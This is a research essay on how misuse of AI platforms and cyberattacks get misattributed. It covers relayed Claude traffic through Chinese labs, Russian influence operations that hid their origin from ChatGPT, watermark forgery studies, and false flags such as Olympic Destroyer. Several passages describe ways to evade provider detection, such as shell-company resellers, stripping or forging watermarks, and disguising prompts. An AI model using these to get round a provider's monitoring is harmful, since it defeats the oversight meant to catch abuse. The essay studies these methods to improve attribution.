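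The Chengdu case is easy to describe wrongly. The account belonged to a fake customer, Moonshot sent the request, and the person who wrote it had deliberately chosen a Chinese product. A headline saying that the Chinese military used Claude for surveillance would be roughly right about whose data reached the model, but readers would wrongly conclude that the military had chosen an American chatbot and evaded Anthropic's ban. Anthropic avoids this mistake by explaining that Moonshot relayed the request. It is a little less careful with the Russian case, which it labels "Russian defense agency" even though the text describes only an IT operator handling the agency's data, who could have been a contractor or an intruder.

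This is misattribution without a false flag, because nobody involved was trying to incriminate anyone. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek deceived it about who held the accounts and their customers about which model was answering. They did both to get the answers, and would have preferred that Anthropic never notice the traffic.

Relaying also makes evidence that investigators normally value less reliable. The language, job titles and internal documents in a conversation can be genuine and still come from someone who never had an account. Request times can also fail to show when the users were working. Anthropic says Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, saved its customers' conversations and replayed them through Claude in more than 400,000 requests. Hundreds of people wrote the messages, in at least a dozen languages, but the timing of the requests reflected when Xiaomi chose to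 process them.

For the same reason, shared accounts are weaker evidence of a shared operator. Some accounts that carried traffic for Alibaba, which ran the largest of these campaigns, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The reseller's name can also mislead. Anthropic found that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

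So a relay mainly introduces errors at the operator level, in addition to the false information already at the account level. The mix of activity on one account may reveal a relay, since a single customer seldom writes police software and debugs a European firm's website on the same day. Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity in account metadata and tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. It has high confidence that it identified the right laboratories in the cases where it named them. But the best evidence of who typed what is in the relaying company's records, which the company has little reason to hand over.

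*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly by 22 September 2026. By then, China's internet regulator had reportedly summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and concentrated on these two because of the examples of customer data in the report. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which broke the story, relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation suggests that the regulator took the claim seriously, though it had not decided on any penalty. If the regulator was acting only on what Anthropic had published, it had no independent evidence.

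In July, the Chinese government rejected a related American accusation that Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. According to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently. This response addressed the copying allegations and came before Anthropic published the claim about relayed customers.

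### Borrowed nationality

Operators who hold their own accounts can still pretend to be from somewhere else. The Russian operators who promoted the International Burke Institute presented it as a group of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to these experts and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet, some by other authors. One article, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs whom the institute's website listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, that she had no association with it. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed.

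All this was aimed at readers. OpenAI's investigators could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked the model to hide traces of the language. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. Someone trying to frame Israel would have had to deceive OpenAI as well as the public, and these operators made little attempt to deceive OpenAI.

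The website also contained a clue, in text that ChatGPT hadn't written. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call a government of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Brandt argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI let the campaign promote itself in many languages without the mistakes that used to expose such efforts. That is probably true of the posts, but a model can't correct mistakes in text that the operators don't run through it.

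The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. In a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it argued that third parties' use of its work was not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This is right in general, since strangers could promote an organisation without its knowledge, or even to discredit it. OpenAI had also left open how the institute was related to the operators. But Brandt notes that the statement was unsigned and didn't address UNICEF's denial of the website's claim that it was a partner.

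Meta's findings give some support to OpenAI's account. After reviewing information from OpenAI, Meta took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated research papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites. The lead came from OpenAI, but Meta could check it against its own data.

Borrowed identities of this kind are common. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage an influencer who criticised the country. The personas made the criticism sound like personal experience, and they would have lost their value if anyone had started investigating them.

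The Russian operation behind the false research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", used real people as well as invented ones. The name comes from a fake persona, "Mia Clark". The operators appear to have controlled the centre through this persona, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk reported that much of what the centre published seemed to be original work by its unsuspecting local employees.

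An investigator who started with those employees could have been badly misled. They would have sincerely denied working for Russia, and they had real research to show for their time. Such witnesses can lead an investigator to the wrong sponsor because their account is accurate except about whom they work for. The operation was exposed through the operators' reports to their superiors, which described the centre. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using ChatGPT to create campaign material.

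Some of Dark Clark's activities come closer to framing. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that the operatives impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as propaganda against Ukraine. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address in the name of a regional education office, possibly for the same scheme. They also used ChatGPT to make scripts for audio recordings and fake leaked documents, which incriminate whoever supposedly wrote them. According to Antoniuk, at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

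Much of this depends on the operators' own reports. Huo reported that OpenAI examined the campaigns they mentioned and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. Even if all the operators' boasts were true, they were trying to mislead schools, editors and voters. They wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, and OpenAI had no trouble recording the right country.

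The clearest attempt at framing in these cases targeted individuals. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, whose work for a local radio station Anthropic had exposed, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. Unlike disguise, this plan involved chosen victims and an authority that was supposed to punish them. But the authority was a national security force, and the operator did not try to make it look as though the victims had used Claude.

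Turning the Burke operation into a false flag against Israel would have taken much more than hiding the Russian. The operators would have had to give OpenAI reasons to suspect the Israeli government in the prompts, the account data and the reports to superiors, as well as on the website. They would also have had to keep all of these consistent for as long as the operation lasted. The actual operation's only links to Israel were a street address and perhaps a few local representatives.

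### Forged evidence outside the platform

Investigators also use evidence that never passed through their own servers, and researchers have tested how well some of it can be faked. Much of that work predates the current models, so its results are best read as a minimum for how well such evidence can be faked now.

Some developers give their models' output a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find later. In text, the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and a passage with unusually many of those words probably came from that model. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that outsiders could imitate several such schemes. For under $50, they could produce text that a detector wrongly credited to the model, or remove the mark from text the model had written, with an average success rate of over 80 percent.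 Image watermarks have a similar weakness. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use a single marked image to forge the mark on others.

A forged watermark could make the public believe that a certain company's model wrote a piece of propaganda, but it could not identify who had requested the text. The error would therefore be about whether the provider was involved at all, not which account was responsible. The provider can often settle whether it was involved by searching its stored conversations for the text. None of the attributions discussed so far depended on a watermark. A forged one would do more harm where outsiders had only the text as evidence and the company's denial sounded self-serving.

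Writing style can help identify an individual operator. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could imitate more than 400 real authors from samples of their writing. The models did fairly well with news and email but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally. That is mildly reassuring for analysts who study hackers' chat messages, but the models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may not have the same difficulty.

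People already use models to imitate the writing style of particular outlets. The operator in the Central African Republic regularly exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels so that the model could analyse and copy their style. The channels were on the operator's own side, so the aim was to produce more propaganda, not to blame a rival. Anthropic did not report how convincing the copies were.

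Code has a style too, and malware authors had planted false clues in real attacks before researchers measured how far automatic tools could be fooled. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck altered code by 204 programmers without changing what the programs did. The accuracy of two methods for identifying the author fell from over 88 percent to 1 percent. The researchers could also make one person's code pass for that of a chosen other person. The result is less relevant now that hackers have models write much of their code, which may leave little personal style to imitate. It still suggests that a stylistic match should count for little unless the working hours, infrastructure and choice of victims fit as well.

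Fabricated threat intelligence could do more damage, since providers compare their cases with what others have published. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write false descriptions of cyber threats. They mixed these with real descriptions and showed them to security professionals, who were as likely to accept the fake ones as the real ones. Current chatbots write far better than GPT-2, so fluent prose and correct jargon are no longer evidence that a report's author did any investigation.

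That experiment measured only whether a description sounded right. An analyst with access to real networks can also look for the files and addresses that a report lists, which an invented attack would not have left. The danger is greater with reports that list no indicators, or that describe a real attack accurately and make a false claim only about who was behind it. Such a claim makes the attribution wrong at the sponsor level, even if the provider has made no mistake about the account.

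### Which routes could blame a chosen state?

Getting an innocent customer blamed is the easiest of these outcomes. Ordinary criminals do it as a side effect of stealing computing time, and in several published cases the customer was blamed, at least until the provider looked more closely. Relaying is the next easiest and happens on a much larger scale, but it requires a company with real customers, and the company doesn't control which of them will say something incriminating.

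Pretending to be from another country is also common and easy, as the Burke Institute and Dark Clark show. It is a weaker route to false blame because it mostly persuades readers, and the company whose model was used still recognised both operations as Russian. Forged outside evidence is harder to rank. The laboratory results give reason to doubt any single watermark, style match or anonymous report, but each experiment deceived a detector or reader examining only one kind of evidence, and an attribution team would normally have several.

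Framing a particular state is hardest because most of these deceptions have to work together. A stolen key can supply a customer's name, but because of the providers' bans, the states most likely to be framed have few legitimate customers to impersonate. A consistent persona can supply an employer, if the employer's real staff, documents and public record don't contradict it. Somebody outside the platform then has to find matching evidence without realising who planted it. The deceiver must do all this without knowing which checks the provider will run or what it already knows about the state. No published case comes close to this, though a successful one would look exactly like an ordinary attribution.

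## What do false flags in cyberattacks show?

Government hackers have planted evidence against other countries several times, and investigators have caught some of them. These cases are the closest precedents for framing a country through an AI platform. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea.

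### The attack and its many suspects

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) gives the fullest account of the attack. In December 2017, hackers got into the network of an IT company that supported the Games and spent the next weeks collecting passwords. At about 7:42 p.m. on 9 February, during the ceremony, they set off a wiper, a program that destroys files. The malware copied the passwords it found on each computer into its own code and used them to spread to the next one. It hit thousands of computers used by the company and the organising committee.

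The Olympics website went down and many spectators could not print their tickets, which left empty seats, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018). Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the ceremony. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that the malware had also stopped ski gates and lifts at several resorts (*The Olympic False Flag*, 2018).

Within days, researchers had found resemblances to the work of three countries. Cisco's security research team, Talos, found two that pointed to Lazarus, North Korea's best-known hacking group. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh. Olympic Destroyer's wiper, like Lazarus's, also overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Talos considered the second resemblance stronger evidence, but another company had already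 published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

Intezer, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, found fragments in Olympic Destroyer linked to three Chinese groups. The malware shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by one of them, APT3. But APT3 had built its tool on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download, so the overlap did not necessarily point to APT3. A function for generating encryption keys was stronger evidence of a Chinese link, because Intezer had previously seen it only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10.

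The case against Russia began with how the malware spread. It used the same Windows administration tools as NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that Britain blamed on Russia in the week after the ceremony. Microsoft reported that the malware also used EternalRomance, a method of breaking into Windows that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Recorded Future, in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), could not confirm that it did. Talos found only unused definitions that matched public test code for a related method. These definitions could have been planted to mislead investigators, or left over from an unfinished feature.

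SecurityWeek's *Researchers Warn Against Knee-Jerk Attribution of ‘Olympic Destroyer’ Attack* concluded that the code was compatible with any of the three countries, a combination of them, or none. By 14 February, Recorded Future suspected that so many unrelated overlaps might indicate a false flag. Its analysts also faulted their own field's methods. A computer can measure exactly how much code two programs share, but a match of one or two functions means very little.

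### The Rich header

The most convincing clue was in the Rich header, a part of the file that few analysts examine. When programmers build a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, a compiler turns each source file into machine code and a linker joins the pieces. The linker usually also writes this header, which lists the tools that made the pieces, near the start of the finished file. *The devil's in the Rich header*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, compares the list to a bill of materials. Each entry gives a tool, its version and the number of items it produced. A program with three C++ source files, for example, has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. The linker scrambles the list using a checksum as the key, and Microsoft has never documented the format.

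A Rich header can serve as a fingerprint because two unrelated projects seldom share the same combination of build tools, versions and counts. Olympic Destroyer's wiper had the same Rich header as malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. Kaspersky knew of no other file, harmless or malicious, that had it.

Kaspersky's analysts spotted the match on 13 February, and the company has given two accounts of their reaction. On the blog, they wrote that the match seemed too good to be true and felt like a false flag from the beginning. According to the press release, they tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered after finding inconsistencies at a hacked site in South Korea. The second account is perhaps more believable because it is less flattering to them. Either way, they waited more than three weeks before publishing.

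The analysts exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed components typical of Visual Studio 6, a 1990s version of Microsoft's programming tools, which was accurate for the Bluenoroff sample. But the wiper referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts reconstructed the program and built it with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header. This showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header onto the wiper.

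Rascagnères and Mercer (2018) of Talos reached the same conclusion in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*. They identified the forged version as Visual Studio 2003, not 6, probably because the header has entries for both, but agreed that the real version was 2010. They also noted that tools for comparing code generally ignore the Rich header. The attackers apparently planted the forged header for a human expert to find.

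The attackers seem to have forgotten to disguise one copy of the wiper, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. It had a genuine header and no delay before shutdown. Kaspersky's analysts think the attackers built it in a hurry, after hitting the hotels. Its timestamp is 10:42. If that is accurate and in GMT, it corresponds to 7:42 p.m. in Korea, the time American prosecutors later gave for the wiper's launch.

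### Blaming Russia

Anyone with a Lazarus sample could have forged the header, so the forgery didn't identify the attackers. Kaspersky found that they had used a VPN and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Both services accepted Bitcoin and had many other customers, so the link to Sofacy was weak, and Kaspersky called the attribution an open question.

Anonymous American intelligence officials told the Washington Post before the closing ceremony that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers. They said it had used North Korean internet addresses to make the intrusion look North Korean. Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, pointed out that the evidence was classified and that nobody outside the intelligence agencies could verify the claim.

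The public case became much stronger in October 2020, when the United States charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors accused two of them of helping to write Olympic Destroyer. They also alleged that the group had spent the months before the attack studying Lazarus's malware to imitate it, and that its members logged into a server in Moscow shortly after the attack to look for news about it. Investigators could not have learned these things from the malware, which suggests that they had access to the officers' accounts or servers, though prosecutors didn't explain how in the indictment.

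The UK government put the likelihood that the unit was responsible at 95 percent or more in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), published when the charges became public. Russia denied responsibility, according to Daily Sabah (2020), and the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) makes clear that the charges are accusations. If the charges are correct, Kaspersky's tentative lead pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit, because Sofacy is another name for Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Unit 26165.

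The attempt to pin the attack on North Korea eventually failed, as Demers said in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, but for a month outsiders had no public proof that the North Korean clue was fake.

It is also unclear how much the officers wanted North Korea to suffer for the attack. Prosecutors say the officers imitated North Korean hackers to hide the attack's source, and that the motive was Russia's anger at its Olympic doping ban. Schneier doubted the doping explanation because he thought blaming North Korea made more sense as a way to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States. According to the British announcement, the attackers disguised themselves as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones. This would suit hiding better than framing, since someone framing a country would presumably want investigators to settle on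 one culprit.

An older Olympic case is closer to pure framing. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies, told the Washington Post that Soviet intelligence had forged Ku Klux Klan leaflets threatening African athletes before the 1984 Games in Los Angeles. The leaflets could embarrass the United States only if people believed Americans had written them. The US government exposed them quickly, and no African athletes withdrew.

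### A jihadist banner and some bad translations

On 8 April 2015, all 12 channels of the French international broadcaster TV5Monde went off the air. Messages from a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate appeared on the broadcaster's website and social media accounts, claiming allegiance to Islamic State and threatening France. The claim was easy to believe three months after the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The Paris prosecutor opened a terrorism investigation the day after the attack.

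The Christian Science Monitor's *French television network hacked by IS-linked group* reported that experts and a French official found the attack unusually advanced for Islamic State. This was a reason to doubt the claim, but they supposed that the group had got better at hacking.

France's cybersecurity agency was more careful. The BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* reports that the agency advised the broadcaster's director-general, Yves Bigot, to say only that the messages claimed to come from Islamic State. Investigators learned that the hackers had entered the network in January and had written software to destroy the particular equipment that controlled the channel's broadcasts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* says the disguise misled the French authorities, which seems fair for the first days but less so for the cybersecurity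 agency.

In June, the security company FireEye told BuzzFeed News (*Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS*) that the Cyber Caliphate's website used the same block of internet addresses as the Russian group APT28, another name for Sofacy. The website also used a server and a domain registrar that APT28 had used before. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that, according to a judicial source, the Islamist theory was no longer the main lead.

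The shared servers weren't conclusive. Another security company, Trend Micro, listed two alternatives in an assessment republished in The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*. Two unrelated groups might have broken in, or the Russians might have passed their access to jihadists. Trend Micro thought the second unlikely because the Russian group had targeted Islamic extremists. France first formally blamed the GRU in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), a decade after the attack. Bigot told the BBC that he had no idea why anyone had chosen TV5Monde.

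Lazarus used a disguise of its own in early 2017, in a campaign against banks in Poland and elsewhere. BAE Systems, a British defence company, found malware whose commands were Russian words in Latin letters. Errors in the grammar suggested that the words came from a translation program. The command for "exit", for example, was *vykhodit*, a form closer to "to be going out", which a Russian programmer would be unlikely to choose. The malware also had technical links to earlier Lazarus work. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* raised the possibility that Russian hackers framed Lazarus in 2018 in return, but its only support for this is the order of events.

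Poor language also exposed a false lead in January 2022, when Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. Hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites with a warning in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. The text referred to old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians, and the image file contained coordinates in Warsaw. Polish readers soon noticed that the Polish looked machine-translated.

Ukrainian officials rejected the Polish lead within about a day, but one of them named a group tied to Belarusian intelligence instead. American prosecutors later blamed the defacements on the people behind WhisperGate, destructive malware that hit Ukraine at the same time. The US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* accuses officers from a third GRU unit, 29155. The planted clue fooled hardly anyone, but the Belarusian attribution seems to have been wrong too.

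False claims of responsibility are still common. In its report on 2025, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote that attackers loudly claim responsibility for their attacks, and not always sincerely. It also found that states and criminals were increasingly sharing tools and methods, which makes similarities between attacks harder to interpret even when nobody has faked them.

### Working through another group's servers

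Turla, a Russian espionage group, has misled investigators in two ways. Recorded Future notes that it once planted unrelated malware on victims' machines. More recently, it has taken over the working systems of other countries' hackers. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) links Turla to the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and CERT-FR (2026) dates the group's activity back to at least 2004.

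In 2019, the British and American governments disclosed that Turla had been using tools and servers that belonged to Iranian hackers. Turla searched for computers the Iranians had already infected. It also got into a control panel the Iranians used to control their victims' machines, and made some of them download its own software. The two governments thought the Iranians almost certainly didn't know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier described two of the Iranian tools as Turla's, and corrected this.

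Turla later did much the same to a Pakistani group. In December 2024, Microsoft and the network company Lumen reported that Turla had been inside the group's command servers since late 2022 and had used that access to put its own backdoors on Afghan government networks. An Afghan investigator who traced an intrusion to one of those servers would have had good reason to blame Pakistan.

Hijacking another state's hacking server is harder to detect than planting a clue because the evidence is real. Olympic Destroyer's header contradicted the program beneath it, but a hijacked Iranian server really is Iranian, and the hackers who run it really did break into the victim's network. The victim can see commands coming from the server but not who is sending them through it. Finding out requires records of the traffic between the server and whoever controls it, which network companies and intelligence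 agencies sometimes have and victims almost never do. The server's owners also can't complain about the hijacking without admitting to their own spying.

Turla may not have cared whom investigators blamed. Taking over another group's operation saves the work of breaking in and also disguises the intruder. But it is a poor way to frame a particular country, because it works only if the intruder has already hacked that country's hackers.

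### How long the errors lasted

| Case | Who the evidence pointed to | Time before a public correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian defacements, 2022 | Poland | About a day |
| Lazarus's Russian commands, 2017 | Russian speakers | Under three weeks |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, and to some extent China | Two weeks for leaked intelligence, four for proof of forgery |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State | Two months |
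| Turla using Iranian systems | Iran | About a year and a half |
| Turla using Pakistani systems | Pakistan | About two years |

The deceptions that took more work generally lasted longer. Anyone can paste Polish text onto a website, but copying a Rich header takes some expertise, and taking over a foreign spy agency's servers is an espionage operation in itself. The exception was TV5Monde, where a banner and a few messages sustained the deception for two months. France had just suffered a jihadist attack and people expected another, which probably helped the deception more than any technical skill did.

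Unlike the other figures, the last two measure how long Turla's activity went unreported. They don't mean that anyone publicly blamed Iran or Pakistan for all that time.

Most of the clues that misled people were ones reporters could understand at once, such as a group's name, a language or a percentage of shared code. Specialists were often cautious. Talos and Recorded Future declined to name a culprit for Olympic Destroyer, and the French agency told Bigot to choose his words carefully.

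The corrections came from evidence that was harder for the attackers to control. Sometimes a planted clue contradicted the rest of the file, or the language was wrong. In other cases, investigators traced servers the attackers had used before, or had intelligence from outside the victim's network. A contradiction could clear a wrongly blamed suspect but seldom identified the attacker. The Rich header removed at least the best evidence against Lazarus, but the case against the GRU depends heavily on intelligence.

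### The false flags that nobody caught

All six false flags failed, in that somebody eventually exposed them. A successful one would be recorded as an ordinary attack by the country it framed. The pattern could therefore be partly an illusion. False flags may usually contain a contradiction, or investigators may recognise only the ones that do.

The number of known false flags doesn't help much in estimating how many escaped detection. Six known cases would imply fewer than one undetected case if investigators expose nine false flags in ten, but 54 if they expose only one in ten. The times in the table also exclude errors that haven't been corrected, so the true average could be much longer.

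Two kinds of evidence exposed the false flag in Olympic Destroyer, so we can partly judge what would have happened if the forgery had been flawless. American officials blamed the GRU before Kaspersky published its proof, and details in the indictment suggest that they had sources the attackers couldn't tamper with. They would probably have reached the same conclusion even if the forged header had contained no mistakes. But the public would then have had to choose between anonymous officials with secret evidence and a technical match that any expert could confirm, and many reasonable people would have believed the match.

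When two methods keep finding the same cases, few are likely to be missing, but only if the methods are independent. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate fish populations, by marking a catch and counting the marked fish in the next one. Discoveries of hacking aren't independent, because an attack that ruins an Olympic ceremony attracts both security companies and intelligence agencies, while a quiet theft from a ministry may attract neither.

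The known cases are unrepresentative in other ways. Russia is the suspected culprit in five of the six, which may reflect both Russian habits and who investigates. Most of the security companies and governments that publish these findings are Western, and they have less reason to expose their own side. Recorded Future's list of groups that have tried to defeat code comparison includes the Lamberts, which other researchers have linked to the CIA. The Lamberts used random clean code as encryption keys to hide and didn't blame anyone else, but their technique shows that Russian groups aren't the only ones with the skill.

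Past cases are good evidence that a false flag can fool competent people for weeks, but much weaker evidence that the truth is usually discovered. Wrong attributions also do harm after they are corrected. Talos warned that a guilty country could cite others' mistakes when it denies an attack, a tactic covered in a later section.

### What carries over to AI accounts

Malware analysts usually start with a finished program and have to guess how its developers worked. An AI provider sees some of the work as it happens. If the GRU officers had used a chatbot to study Lazarus's wipers, the provider might have recorded them preparing the imitation. But they could have done that research on a different platform from the rest of the work, and a provider can't see what its users do elsewhere.

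An AI provider can run a check similar to the one that exposed the forged Rich header by comparing what users claim to be with what they do, as Anthropic did with the drone developers who claimed Russian state funding. Long conversations give a deceiver many more chances to slip up than a file header does. A later section describes analysts' formal methods for weighing such contradictions.

Chatbots can now correct bad grammar like that in the Lazarus malware and the Ukrainian defacements, so such mistakes will expose fewer deceivers. Their prompts may still expose them, as happened with the Burke Institute's promoters, but a deceiver who expected the provider to read the prompts would take more care.

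AI companies have little of the kind of evidence that corrected the hardest cases unless a partner such as Microsoft or a network operator shares it. Server records linked TV5Monde's attackers to APT28, and traffic behind the Iranian and Pakistani servers exposed Turla. Stolen keys pose the same problem as the servers Turla took over, because both are genuine and neither shows who is using it.

The biggest difference is that outsiders could check the findings about Olympic Destroyer, whereas they usually can't check findings based on an AI provider's conversations. Several companies had copies of the malware within days and disagreed with one another in public. Kaspersky is Russian, which might have made some readers suspicious of its finding that cleared North Korea, but they didn't have to trust the company because anyone with the two files could repeat the comparison. If one company had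 held the only copy and published the preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, nobody else could have compared the header with the program.

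## Has anyone turned a platform's abuse detection against a rival?

No published case shows a state using an AI model so that the model's provider would blame another state. The misuse reports issued since February 2024 describe many disguises, but nothing in them suggests that the operators wanted the provider to name a particular government. The nearest precedents come from social media and a criminal case in India, and each matches only part of the scenario.

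The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. As with cyberattacks, a successful false flag would be attributed to the wrong country. The 40 or so networks that OpenAI had reported by October 2025 are also a small and selective sample. An investigator who suspected planted evidence might ban the account without naming a sponsor, so readers would see an unattributed case or no report at all.

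Even amateurs can keep such an operation secret. The reporter Scott Shane, who exposed two deceptive campaigns in a 2017 American election, told the radio programme On the Media that he knew of them only because insiders had talked to him, and that without an insider "you would never know". An intelligence service presumably leaks less than a group of political consultants.

The lack of reported cases makes it unlikely that states are doing this often and carelessly. Providers would probably have caught some of the attempts, and a company that saw through a false flag would have good reason to publicise it. A few careful attempts could easily have gone unnoticed.

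### Project Birmingham

In October 2017, two months before a special election for a US Senate seat in Alabama, thousands of Russian-looking Twitter accounts began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. The Washington Examiner's *Roy Moore campaign doesn’t know why Russian Twitter bots are following him* reported that his following grew from about 27,000 on a Friday to 47,000 the next Monday. The campaign said it had never bought followers and asked Twitter to investigate.

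Congress was then looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the story spread easily. The New York Post's headline was "Roy Moore flooded with fake Russian Twitter followers". Some journalists doubted the story because the accounts had profile information in Cyrillic, which seemed too obvious a mistake. Moore's campaign blamed the Democratic candidate, Doug Jones. Moon (2017), in *Roy Moore’s Twitter account sees a Russian invasion*, thought this unlikely because Jones had only joined Twitter a few weeks earlier. Jones's spokesman called the accusation a "disgusting and pathetic lie".

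Jones won by 21,924 votes. A year later, the New York Times obtained an internal report on Project Birmingham, a secret effort to help Jones. Jones (2019) attached the article to a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The article quotes the report's boast of an "elaborate 'false flag' operation" that had planted the idea that a Russian botnet, a network of automated accounts, was promoting Moore. According to the report, the project also tied the botnet to the Moore campaign's digital director, "making it appear as if he had purchased the accounts".

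If the boast was true, the operation made Russia look like Moore's helper and a campaign official look like the buyer. But the organisers were Americans trying to win a domestic election, with no state behind them. Russia was useful to them mainly because voters already distrusted it. There is no evidence that Jones knew.

Timberg, Romm and colleagues report in *Secret campaign to use Russian-inspired tactics in 2017 Alabama election stirs anxiety* that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $750,000 to American Engagement Technologies, a start-up run by the former Obama administration official Mikey Dickerson. The start-up spent $100,000 of this on New Knowledge, a company that investigated online disinformation. New Knowledge later co-wrote a report on Russian disinformation for the Senate Intelligence Committee, and its chief executive, Jonathon Morgan, had worked on a public dashboard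 that tracked Russian activity. People with that background would have known what analysts look for in a real Russian botnet, but the Cyrillic profiles suggest that whoever chose the accounts was thinking more about newspaper readers.

The participants disagree about who did what. Dickerson said New Knowledge wrote the report, and that he learned of the false flag only when he received the report in early 2018. Morgan denied that the company had written it and told the New York Times that the botnet "does not ring a bell". He admitted to creating a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservative Alabamians and to spending less than $10 on retweets, but called this a small research project. Hoffman apologised and said he hadn't known how his money was used.

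New Knowledge also changed its account of its role. Shane said Morgan first told him the company had played no part, then publicly acknowledged that it had. According to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022), the company denied using Twitter at all for its Alabama work and reported spending $10,536 on Facebook advertising. Morgan had earlier told the Washington Post that the figure was about $30,000.

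It is also unclear whether the project created the botnet or only took credit for it. The internal report doesn't say that the organisers bought the accounts, and BuzzFeed News, which obtained a copy, could not establish who did. The organisers might have noticed fake followers that somebody else had bought and pointed reporters to them.

Other evidence supports parts of the report. It dates the Facebook page's first contact with a write-in candidate to 18 November, which matches the memory of Mac Watson, a patio supplier and write-in candidate. It also describes helping the candidate gain Twitter followers, and Watson's following did jump from about 100 to about 10,000, though New Knowledge denies causing this. So the author had inside knowledge, and it is plausible that somebody connected with the project was buying followers. But the report also claims that the project moved enough votes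 to decide the election, which political analysts doubted, so its other claims of success deserve some suspicion too.

No official body determined who was behind the botnet. The FEC commissioners voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint, according to *MUR #7562*, the public record of the case. They reasoned that the alleged conduct did not appear to break campaign finance law even if it had happened, so they didn't need to decide who was responsible.

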